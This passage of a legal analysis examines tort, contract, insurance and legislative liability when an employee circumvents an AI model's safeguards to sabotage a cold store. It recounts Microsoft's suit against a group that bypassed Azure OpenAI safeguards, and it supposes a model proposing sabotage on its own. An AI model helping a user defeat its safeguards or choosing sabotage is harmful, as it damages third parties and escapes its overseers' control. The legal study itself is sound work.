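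*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) concerned gun makers whose products reached Mexican cartels through American dealers. Mexico argued that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and kept supplying them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to police (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped bring about.

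Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports that the case arose under the 2005 statute that protects the gun industry, and that the ruling stopped short of general immunity. Hosts have no comparable statute, and they are much closer to the wrongdoer than a gun maker is because they contract directly with the customer and can suspend the account. Even so, knowing generally that some customers circumvent safeguards would not make a host an accomplice to the employee's attack.

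*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is the case most favorable to hosts. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* reports that the internet provider Cox received more than 163,000 notices over two years that its subscribers were infringing copyright. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The justices ruled for Cox because a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended" its service for that purpose, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The record companies could prove that intent only by showing that Cox had encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes that internet access has many lawful uses, so it was not tailored to infringement.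 A general-purpose model would pass the same test.

*Cox* does not bind a court deciding the cold store's claim, because ordinary aiding and abetting is a matter of state law. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that copyright law has no statutory rules on contributory liability, so the justices have often borrowed from patent law. In California, a defendant can be liable if it actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial assistance, even if it did not want the wrong to happen. Suppose a host's reviewer understood that the employee was attacking the store and let the session continue to avoid losing the account. The *Cox* test would probably excuse the host, but a California judge might hold it liable.

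Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's test and would have kept other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). *Taamneh* is likely to influence state judges more than *Cox* because it drew on the common law of aiding and abetting, although it too interpreted a federal statute.

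None of the three cases decided what a careless company owes to someone whose property its customer destroys. A host sued for negligence would still cite *Cox* and argue that judges should not use negligence law to impose a duty to police customers when copyright law rejects that duty. The argument is strongest for a company that only rents out computers, much as Cox only supplied an internet connection. It is weaker for a host that ran the model and had already chosen to monitor it.

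### When Microsoft was the plaintiff

Microsoft has also sued over the abuse of its AI service, in a case filed in federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and made public the next month. Microsoft alleged that a group had used stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service, got around the safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The judge let Microsoft seize a website the group used. In February 2025, Microsoft publicly identified four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

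The group's members had no valid permission, so Microsoft could rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers. It would have a harder time using the Act against the logistics firm's employee, because the firm had given him a valid account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a license-plate database for a bribe, because he was allowed to use the database. Microsoft could argue that the safeguards put parts of the model off limits to the employee, but a claim against the firm for breach of Microsoft's terms would be simpler. The cold store's owner could use the Act against the employee more easily, since nobody had given him permission to enter the store's systems.

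The suit could also help people who want to sue Microsoft. Microsoft said it had discovered the abuse in July 2024, and it later traced the people involved and cut off their access. A victim could cite this as evidence of what a host can do once it investigates.

### Would liability make hosts watch more closely?

Lior would give hosts a share of liability if their own choices contributed to the harm, a condition that separates the roles well. Renting out a server contributes very little, but a host that exempts a risky customer from review or closes an alert unread could have chosen otherwise.

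The case for such a rule is that hosts now have a commercial reason to monitor less. Large customers want privacy, and a host that insists on reading their prompts may lose them to a rival. If the host exempts them from monitoring and misses an attack, somebody else bears the loss. Liability would give the host a reason to investigate before exempting a customer, and perhaps to charge more for the exemption. Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

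Closer monitoring would also expose the business secrets and personal data of many innocent customers. A host afraid of being sued may suspend accounts too readily. Cox warned that its opponents' rule would force it to disconnect whole households, hospitals and universities over one person's downloads. Similarly, a host that suspended the logistics firm's account over one planner's behavior could halt every delivery the firm had scheduled.

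A host could also respond by giving up control. If liability depends on the safeguards a host runs, its easiest defense is to run none and move customers onto rented computers where it can't see what they do. Courts could discourage this by treating the removal of a safeguard as a choice the host can be held liable for. That would work against a host that stopped monitoring a customer it had reason to distrust, but not against one that had never monitored its customers.

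## How is the loss divided, and can contracts or insurance move it?

Suppose the cold store's owner wins against the employee, the logistics firm and the developer. It cannot collect the full $10 million from each of them, so the court has to divide the loss. Each defendant's final payment also depends on the employee's assets, the contracts between the companies and their insurance coverage.

### What the user has done wrong

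The employee is liable to the owner for the food. He has also broken the rules of the service, but only the company that set those rules has a claim against him for that. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, still contain the ban on bypassing safeguards at issue in *Raine*. Microsoft's acceptable use policy bars business customers, and anyone who uses the service through them, from evading restrictions in "metaprompts", the standing instructions that govern how a model behaves.

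Computer-crime law is more lenient toward a permitted user than toward an intruder. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had knowingly broken his department's rule against personal use of a database he was allowed to access, but the US Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The majority described liability under the Act as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" that depends on whether a person may enter a computer, or a part of it such as a folder, regardless of motive. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, people would commit crimes by reading the news at work or embellishing a dating profile.

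An identity check that keeps most users away from a model's hacking abilities looks like a gate. A trained refusal fits the idea less well, because the employee was allowed to send the model any message and found one that worked. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the Supreme Court did not decide whether a gate has to be a technical barrier. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it is also unclear whether terms of service alone can close a gate.

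If other courts follow a March 2026 ruling, the firm could not have given the employee permission to enter the cold store's own computers. In that case, described in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a federal judge provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts because Amazon had not given permission, even though the account holders had. Perplexity's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in June.

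A claim under the Act might not cover the owner's whole loss, though. The *Van Buren* majority read the Act's damages provisions as focused on technological harm, such as corrupted files. The owner could seek the cost of restoring its control system under the Act, but it would be safer to claim for the food under ordinary tort law.

### Dividing $10 million

Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the employee, 25% to the logistics firm for poor supervision and 15% to the developer for a weak safeguard. The employee has $200,000. In this example, nobody blames the cloud host, and the employee acted on a private grudge (version B), so the firm is liable only for its own negligence.

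Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The firm pays $2.5 million and the developer $1.5 million. The employee owes $6 million but can pay only $0.2 million. The owner receives $4.2 million and bears the rest of the loss.

Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the whole loss from any one defendant. If the owner chooses the developer, the developer pays $10 million and can then seek contribution, meaning it can claim the other defendants' shares from them. It recovers $2.5 million from the firm and $0.2 million from the employee, so it bears $7.3 million of the loss although it was 15% at fault.

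Some states avoid that result by dividing the amount the employee cannot pay among the defendants who can pay. The shortfall is $5.8 million. The firm and the developer were at fault in the ratio 25 to 15, so the firm pays five-eighths of it, $3.625 million, and the developer pays three-eighths, $2.175 million.

| Who pays (millions) | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several, shortfall reallocated | Several liability, firm also vicariously liable |
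|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 60% | $0.2 | $0.2 | $0.2 |
| Logistics firm | 25% | $2.5 | $6.125 | $8.3 |
| Developer | 15% | $1.5 | $3.675 | $1.5 |
| Owner receives | | $4.2 | $10 | $10 |

The last column shows what could happen in version A, where the employee was trying to win business. If the firm is vicariously liable, it owes the employee's share as well as its own. In a state with several liability, a ruling that he acted within the scope of employment could be worth $5.8 million to the owner. Under joint and several liability, the owner gets $10 million with or without the ruling, which matters mainly to the firm and the developer.

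English law generally keeps joint and several liability for a single loss like this one. American states vary widely. California keeps it for economic losses, such as spoiled food, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

### Owing the wrongdoer's share

Section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) would stop a careless developer from reducing what it owes by pointing to the attack its safeguard was supposed to prevent. Under that section, a defendant that failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional tort owes the wrongdoer's share in addition to its own. The developer could have to pay up to $7.5 million and the firm up to $8.5 million, although the owner could not collect more than $10 million in all.

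Section 14 fits safeguards well if the court accepts that the developer owed the owner a duty, because a filter against cyberattacks exists to stop people like the employee. The argument is weaker if the developer's fault was more general, such as a rushed release, because the owner would have to connect that fault to the specific risk of sabotage.

Courts disagree about the principle. Decisions from Kansas, Florida and Tennessee, cited in the Indiana Supreme Court's *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), do not let a careless defendant reduce its liability by blaming a criminal it should have guarded against. But the Indiana court declined to adopt section 14 in that case, in which a customer's estate had sued the owner of business premises for failing to protect the customer from a crime. Indiana's legislature had told juries to compare all kinds of fault, including intentional wrongs, and had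 abolished joint and several liability and contribution. The court thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the criminal's share with no right to recover it from the criminal. It cited Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota as taking a similar approach.

The Indiana judges saw several liability as part of a fair exchange, because the same statute let victims recover even if they were partly to blame. The cold store's owner did nothing wrong, so it would be disadvantaged by several liability without needing the protection for victims who are partly to blame.

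Leaving the employee out of the lawsuit would not necessarily help the injured person. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), a worker at a company caring for disabled people had sexually assaulted a child. There was evidence that an earlier employer had dismissed him for sexual abuse and that the company's interviewer never asked about his previous jobs. The parents dropped their claims against the worker, who was in prison for fifteen years to life, and pursued the company. The Utah Supreme Court held that the company owed the child a duty of care but could ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the worker. Indiana juries can also assign fault to someone who was not sued.

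The Washington Supreme Court applied a different rule in *Tegman* (2003), separating the damages caused by intentional acts and holding the careless defendants liable only for the rest. That rule is hard to apply to the cold store, where one shutdown spoiled everything and nobody could identify crates that carelessness alone had ruined.

Juries can reduce the effect of several liability by assigning a careless defendant a larger share of the fault. *Santelli* cites an earlier Indiana case in which the court upheld a larger share for a careless business than for the attacker, because the jury could have found that the crime would not have been possible without the carelessness. The developer in the cold-store case might therefore be assigned 40% of the fault instead of 15% if its records showed that it had ignored repeated warnings.

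These rules also affect whether courts should recognize a duty. Goldberg and Zipursky object that the American Law Institute tries to turn disputes about a remote defendant's responsibility into disputes about percentages. That compromise is tolerable under several liability, where a developer with 15% of the fault risks 15% of the loss. If section 14 applies, the same developer risks 75% of the loss, and a judge might be more reluctant to find a duty.

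### What the contracts do

The companies can agree among themselves to divide the loss differently. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement both make the business customer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's customers also promise not to let their users bypass safety mitigations. If an outsider sues over use that broke the rules, the customer must indemnify the developer, which means covering the claim.

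If the logistics firm had signed such terms, the developer could ask it to repay the whole $3.675 million from the reallocated division. The firm would then bear $9.8 million, everything except what the employee paid. The firm could shift little of its own loss to the developer. Both contracts generally limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the limit does not apply to indemnities. A firm that spent $60,000 a year might recover no more than $60,000 from the developer for a weak safeguard while owing it millions. OpenAI's agreement lifts the limit for gross negligence or willful misconduct, so the firm could recover more if the developer ignored an alert than if it made an ordinary mistake.

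The firm would have a reasonable argument against repaying everything. American courts often refuse to enforce a promise to cover another party's negligence unless the contract makes that clear. Frankfurt Kurnit, the law firm whose analysis PYMNTS reported, expects courts to be skeptical when a company that designed or controlled the agent tries to disclaim responsibility. Anthropic's terms also exclude claims to the extent they arise from its own willful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. A court might make the firm repay the $2.175 million the developer paid because the employee had no money, but not the $1.5 million for the developer's own fault. The firm would then pay $8.3 million, the same as if it had been vicariously liable.

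In the cold-store example, though, the firm bought access through a cloud host, so the host's terms might govern instead. The developer could then enforce an indemnity only if those terms or a separate agreement gave it one.

Developers also promise to protect their customers, but mostly against intellectual property claims, and that protection can lapse when someone gets round a safeguard. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), protection against infringement claims over a model's output does not apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* quotes a similar exception from Google for customers who circumvent its filters.

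Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers who use its Azure OpenAI service to generate text or code to keep the filter against circumvention switched on and set to block. A customer that wants Microsoft to defend it must show that it met the requirements. The commitment would not have covered a spoiled cold store, but the firm could also lose its protection in a separate copyright dispute over the same output because one employee circumvented the safeguards.

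Consumer contracts protect developers less, because individuals seldom have much money. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to indemnify the company even for the users' own crimes, but that promise is worth little from someone who cannot pay a judgment. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses. As far as the law allows, both companies limit what they owe a consumer to the greater of $100 or a set period's fees, which is six months for Anthropic and 12 months for OpenAI. These limits could matter if the user or the user's estate sues.

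The limits do not apply to the cold store's owner, because two companies cannot agree to reduce what someone outside their contract may claim from either of them. The owner is also not bound by OpenAI's arbitration clause, which sends users' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. The owner can collect from the developer whatever the law allows, and the developer then has to seek reimbursement from the firm. If the firm has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the loss despite its indemnity.

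### What insurance might cover

The employee's own insurer will almost certainly refuse to pay, because liability policies ordinarily exclude harm that the insured person expected or intended. The firm did not expect or intend the harm, and in *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), the Supreme Court of California held that a general liability policy could cover an employer accused of carelessly hiring and supervising a worker who deliberately hurt someone. General liability is the standard policy that American businesses buy against claims for injury and property damage, so it is the firm's best hope of having an insurer pay its share.

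Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude AI from that cover using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. The same set of new forms includes an exclusion for assault or battery (PropertyCasualty360, 2025), which would matter more in a case about a shooting than in one about spoiled food. The three AI exclusions described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) would affect the logistics firm differently.

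| ISO form | What it excludes when generative AI causes it | Effect on the firm's cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation | Probably removes cover for the food |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | Leaves cover for the food in place |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | Matters mainly if the firm sold the assistant to others |

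The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". A general-purpose model clearly qualifies, even when the harm comes from commands and nobody reads its answers. The firm could argue that the loss arose from its employee's malice, not from AI. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favor. No leading case had tested the wording when Insurance Journal reported in July 2026.

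The exclusions are optional, and it is unclear how many policies contain them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them and that she expected rapid adoption. A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it, which the industry calls "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are moving away from this ambiguity, more often by excluding AI than by expressly covering it.

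The insurer Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and benefit-plan managers. The exclusion extends to a company's own AI policies and procedures. If the logistics firm's shareholders sued its directors for handing out accounts without supervision, an exclusion like that could leave the directors without cover.

An exclusion in the firm's policy can also increase what the developer pays. Suppose the firm is uninsured for the loss and can pay only $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe $7.8 million, and its indemnity from the firm would be practically worthless. Under several liability, the developer would still pay $1.5 million, and the owner would receive only $3.7 million. A developer therefore has a reason to ask whether its business customers are insured for AI.

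Some insurers now sell the missing cover separately. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* names Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo. Testudo, a start-up, planned to sell policies through the Lloyd's market in London, with cover that was to include injury and property damage caused by "reliance on, or interaction with" a model's output. The policies were meant for companies that use other people's AI, and excluded developers, vendors selling AI as a service, and companies that adapt a general model into their own application. The logistics firm could buy one if it used an off-the-shelf planning assistant, but perhaps not if it had built its own. It would also need to check whether the policy covered deliberate sabotage by its staff.

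In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, explains why such cover is difficult to price. An agent's audit trail is thin and its behavior is not deterministic, so it can be hard to reconstruct what it did and why. Claims may also fall under cyber, professional or general liability policies. Circumvention makes pricing harder still, since an insurer would have to estimate how often a customer's employees will try to misuse the model as well as how often the model makes mistakes. Detailed logs would help with both problems, and an insurer could make them a condition of cover.

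The owner may have property insurance on the food. If so, that insurer would pay first and usually take over the owner's claims, up to the amount it paid. The AI exclusions in the firm's liability policy would not affect that payment, but they could determine how much the owner's insurer recovers afterward.

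## What have legislatures decided?

Legislatures can change who is liable, while contracts and insurance only shift the loss once someone is. California has taken one defense away from people and companies that develop or use AI, and the European Union has made developers liable for harm from defective software, even without proof of fault. Neither law mentions circumvention, so courts will have to decide how rules written mainly for other problems apply when someone deliberately does wrong. In the US Congress, some proposals would give victims new claims, and others could take existing ones away.

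### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule is section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). It began as AB 316, which passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*).

The law changes little when a user has defeated the safeguards, because the developer's natural defense is that a person, not the model, caused the harm, and it can still argue that. Defendants keep every other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can offer evidence that somebody else was at fault. The developer could therefore still argue that the employee would have found another model, or that a jury should put most of the blame on him. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill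 No. 316* (2025), the bill as introduced, had no clause preserving these defenses.

Blaming him would not reduce what the cold store's owner can collect, though, because California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses.

AB 316 matters more when the user and the model each supplied part of the plan. Suppose the employee got around the safeguards and asked only for a way to win the store's customers, and the model came up with the idea of shutting down the refrigeration. The developer, the logistics firm and the employee would each be tempted to argue that the model chose sabotage on its own. AB 316 would deny all three that defense, because each of them developed or used the model.

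The boundary of the ban is unclear because a developer may offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen the model's behavior, which is close to saying that the model acted autonomously. A sensible reading would let the developer show what it knew and could have discovered, but not use the model's independence itself as an excuse. The law also creates no new claim, so the owner still has to prove that the developer or the firm did something wrong.

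### Which victims the EU directive helps

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, including software that customers use through the cloud, and so settles the question that troubled the judge in *Garcia*. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date, 9 December, would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, so a correction in May 2026 changed it. An older model stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

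The cold store's owner cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded. Either rule excludes a company's commercial stock. A private collector who kept wine in the same building could claim for the wine, and people injured in a shooting could claim for their injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm. The directive does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

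Victims who qualify may be able to sue several parties under the directive. The developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a firm that puts its own name on the product or builds it for its own use. If the logistics firm had built its planning assistant around another company's model, the collector could sue both companies. If the developer is outside the EU, the importer or the developer's authorized representative is also liable. A cloud host that only distributes the model is liable only if nobody else in the chain can be identified within the EU and the host fails to name such a party within a month of being asked.

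### Is circumvention a foreseeable use?

Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". The recitals, explanatory notes that guide judges but don't bind them, include passages that each side could cite.

The developer would point out that a European Union recital extends foreseeable use only to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behavior of children. Another recital, about when courts should presume a defect, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would exclude sabotage because it is unlawful, though predictable.

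The collector would cite the recital on outsiders who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability. It treats a product as defective if the vulnerability makes it less safe than the public is entitled to expect. That recital fits a defeated safeguard better, because a safeguard is meant to withstand misuse. But the collector would have to show that the safeguard was weaker than people could reasonably expect, and a novel attack that defeated a good safeguard might not be enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union may eventually have to decide which recital governs.

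A developer cannot escape liability by publishing its safeguards' failure rates, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also makes the defect easier to prove. Once the collector shows a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the collector only has to show that a defect is likely. An American plaintiff in a state that requires proof of a safer design has no comparable help.

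### Control, alteration and other people's crimes

The timing problem in the American guard cases largely disappears. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the product is still within its control and the defect comes from software or from a lack of updates needed for safety. The ability to supply updates counts as control. A developer whose safeguard was sound at launch could therefore be liable for leaving a newly discovered weakness open. It could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the weakness, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Releasing a better filter later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

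Responsibility can move to anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. A company that downloads a model, trains away its safeguards and sells the result becomes the manufacturer of the modified model. The cold-store employee would not, because he neither modified the model nor supplied it to anyone. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer has arguably consented to the modification, so the altered model would remain within its control. This result is much less favorable to developers than *Robinson*, the New York molding-machine case. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect some releases of model weights.

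The directive's most important rule for circumvention is article 13, under which a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. If the collector's wine was worth €40,000 and the developer was 15% at fault, the developer would owe €6,000 under several liability. Under the directive, it would owe the full €40,000, which no contract could limit, but it could then try to recover some of that from the employee or the firm under national law.

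### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

Each EU member state had to have national legislation implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Austria had consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. If a state is late, a victim ordinarily cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may have a claim against the state. The directive does not apply in England, which left the EU before its adoption and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

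The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the harm. Both businesses and individuals could have used it, so it would have helped the cold store's owner more than the directive that passed. The Commission dropped it on 11 February 2025, according to Law360.

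Some politicians want the withdrawn liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted new rules to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets duties that regulators enforce, and regulators' fines don't compensate the people harmed.

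### The AI LEAD Act

The main American bill on liability is the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A developer would be strictly liable if its system was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Defeating a model's safeguards easily qualifies as foreseeable misuse. In a claim over defective design, the victim would usually also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

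The developer would not be liable under the strict liability provision for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change to the product that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. Prompting a model leaves it unchanged, and developers expect people to attempt circumvention, so the employee's conduct probably would not count as a substantial modification. Training the safeguards out of downloaded weights is clearly a change, but a developer that publishes weights may have trouble arguing that it did not anticipate this.

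The bill calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a "deployer", even if the use is personal. A deployer who intentionally misuses the system would be liable as if they were the developer if the misuse was "the proximate cause" of the harm.

| Party | Position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Employee | Liable as a developer for intentional misuse |
| Logistics firm | Dismissed from the federal claim if the developer is in court and can pay, unless the firm itself misused or substantially modified the model |
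| Cloud host | Probably the same as the firm, if it operates the model for customers |
| Developer | Liable if its careless design or a defect was a proximate cause |

The logistics firm's position depends on whether the employee's intentional misuse counts as the firm's own. The bill has no rule on that, so judges would probably fall back on whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the firm could owe everything the developer would have owed, even if the firm had done nothing wrong.

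The developer might argue that if the employee's misuse was *the* proximate cause, its own design could not have been one. That reading is hard to defend, because another section expressly allows developers and deployers to share fault. The sharing rule is badly drafted. It would make each party "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused, which is close to a contradiction, so the owner's claim against the developer could be for either $1.5 million or $10 million.

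The owner might not be able to sue under the bill, which lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals as those who may bring a claim. The bill defines "person" to include companies but uses "individual" here, even though it describes its subject as harm "to business or consumer". Congress could fix this by changing "individual" to "person".

The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability for harm its product caused. A cap that lets the logistics firm recover only $60,000 from a careless developer could well be void. An indemnity might remain enforceable because it moves liability to the customer instead of limiting it.

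The sponsors argue, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*, that holding companies accountable for their choices will encourage safer systems without prescribing how to build them. The National Law Review objects that the bill would unfairly apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm had happened earlier. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* showed the bill still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and PolicyRisk listed it as introduced at the end of August. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it because Durbin is retiring.

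### Liability for hacking by AI agents

Hawley also has a narrower plan, which would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also apply criminal penalties for hacking to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents.

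The cold-store attack is a hacking incident, but recklessness is a demanding standard that generally requires consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer with decent safeguards has not done that just because one user defeated them. A developer that knew of a common way around its safeguards and left it working for months might have been reckless. The owner would therefore gain little from such a rule unless ordinary negligence claims were still available.

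Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at a September hearing to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws requiring proof of intent could be hard to apply to AI agents. The intent requirement is no obstacle to prosecuting the cold-store employee, who plainly intended the damage. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel stressed the need to stay ahead of China, so the proposal has little support in his own party.

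### Bills that would override state law

Almost all of the cold store owner's claims arise under state law, so a federal law that overrode state AI rules could matter more than any new federal right. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft also required twice-yearly audits of leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

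Whether such a law would block the owner's lawsuit depends on its exact words. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court allowed an injury suit although a federal statute barred conflicting state boat-safety laws and regulations. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices did block injury suits. A freeze limited to AI *development* might block the owner's claim that the developer trained its model badly but not a claim that a reviewer closed an alert unread, because only the first seems to challenge development.

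Senators were negotiating a different deal in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, but override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

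The owner's position would depend largely on whom the developer owes that duty to. If victims could enforce it, the owner could sue even in New York, where courts may not currently recognize a duty. If only the commerce secretary could enforce it, and the law also displaced state claims, the owner would be worse off than now. The talks had already run into disagreements over how far to go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would displace only state rules that conflict with it and let states adopt stronger protections.

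### Protection in return for safety measures

Some state bills would create safe harbors, which shield developers that meet set conditions. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025), which drew on a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models. Developers could have used the certificate as a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. This version favored developers in misuse cases because the certificate would have helped them even against a victim who had done nothing wrong.

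A safe harbor shifts the developer's share of the loss to someone else. Suppose a jury again assigns 60% of the fault to the employee, 25% to the logistics firm and 15% to a certified developer that owes nothing. Under joint and several liability, the firm would pay $9.8 million, since the employee has only $0.2 million. Under several liability, the owner would receive $2.7 million instead of $4.2 million. Neither the firm nor the owner controls the model's built-in safeguards.

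An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms" if they publish safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would lose this protection. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could be liable to the cold store's owner for $10 million of spoiled food, but not to the victims of a disaster that caused $1 billion in property damage.

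## Which rules do scholars propose?

The bills reflect a dispute among legal scholars over whether a developer should pay when a user deliberately misuses its model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would make developers pay for harm from their models' most dangerous capabilities, no matter how careful they had been. Dean Ball, whose ideas influenced California's SB 813, would protect a certified developer unless its conduct was much worse than careless. Other scholars propose rules between these two.

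### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat the development of the most advanced AI much like blasting with dynamite and other abnormally dangerous activities, which are already subject to strict liability. He objects that current law makes victims prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, according to a summary of his work in *Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”*.

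The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines a proposal to hold developers strictly liable and require them to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. Developers would also owe punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

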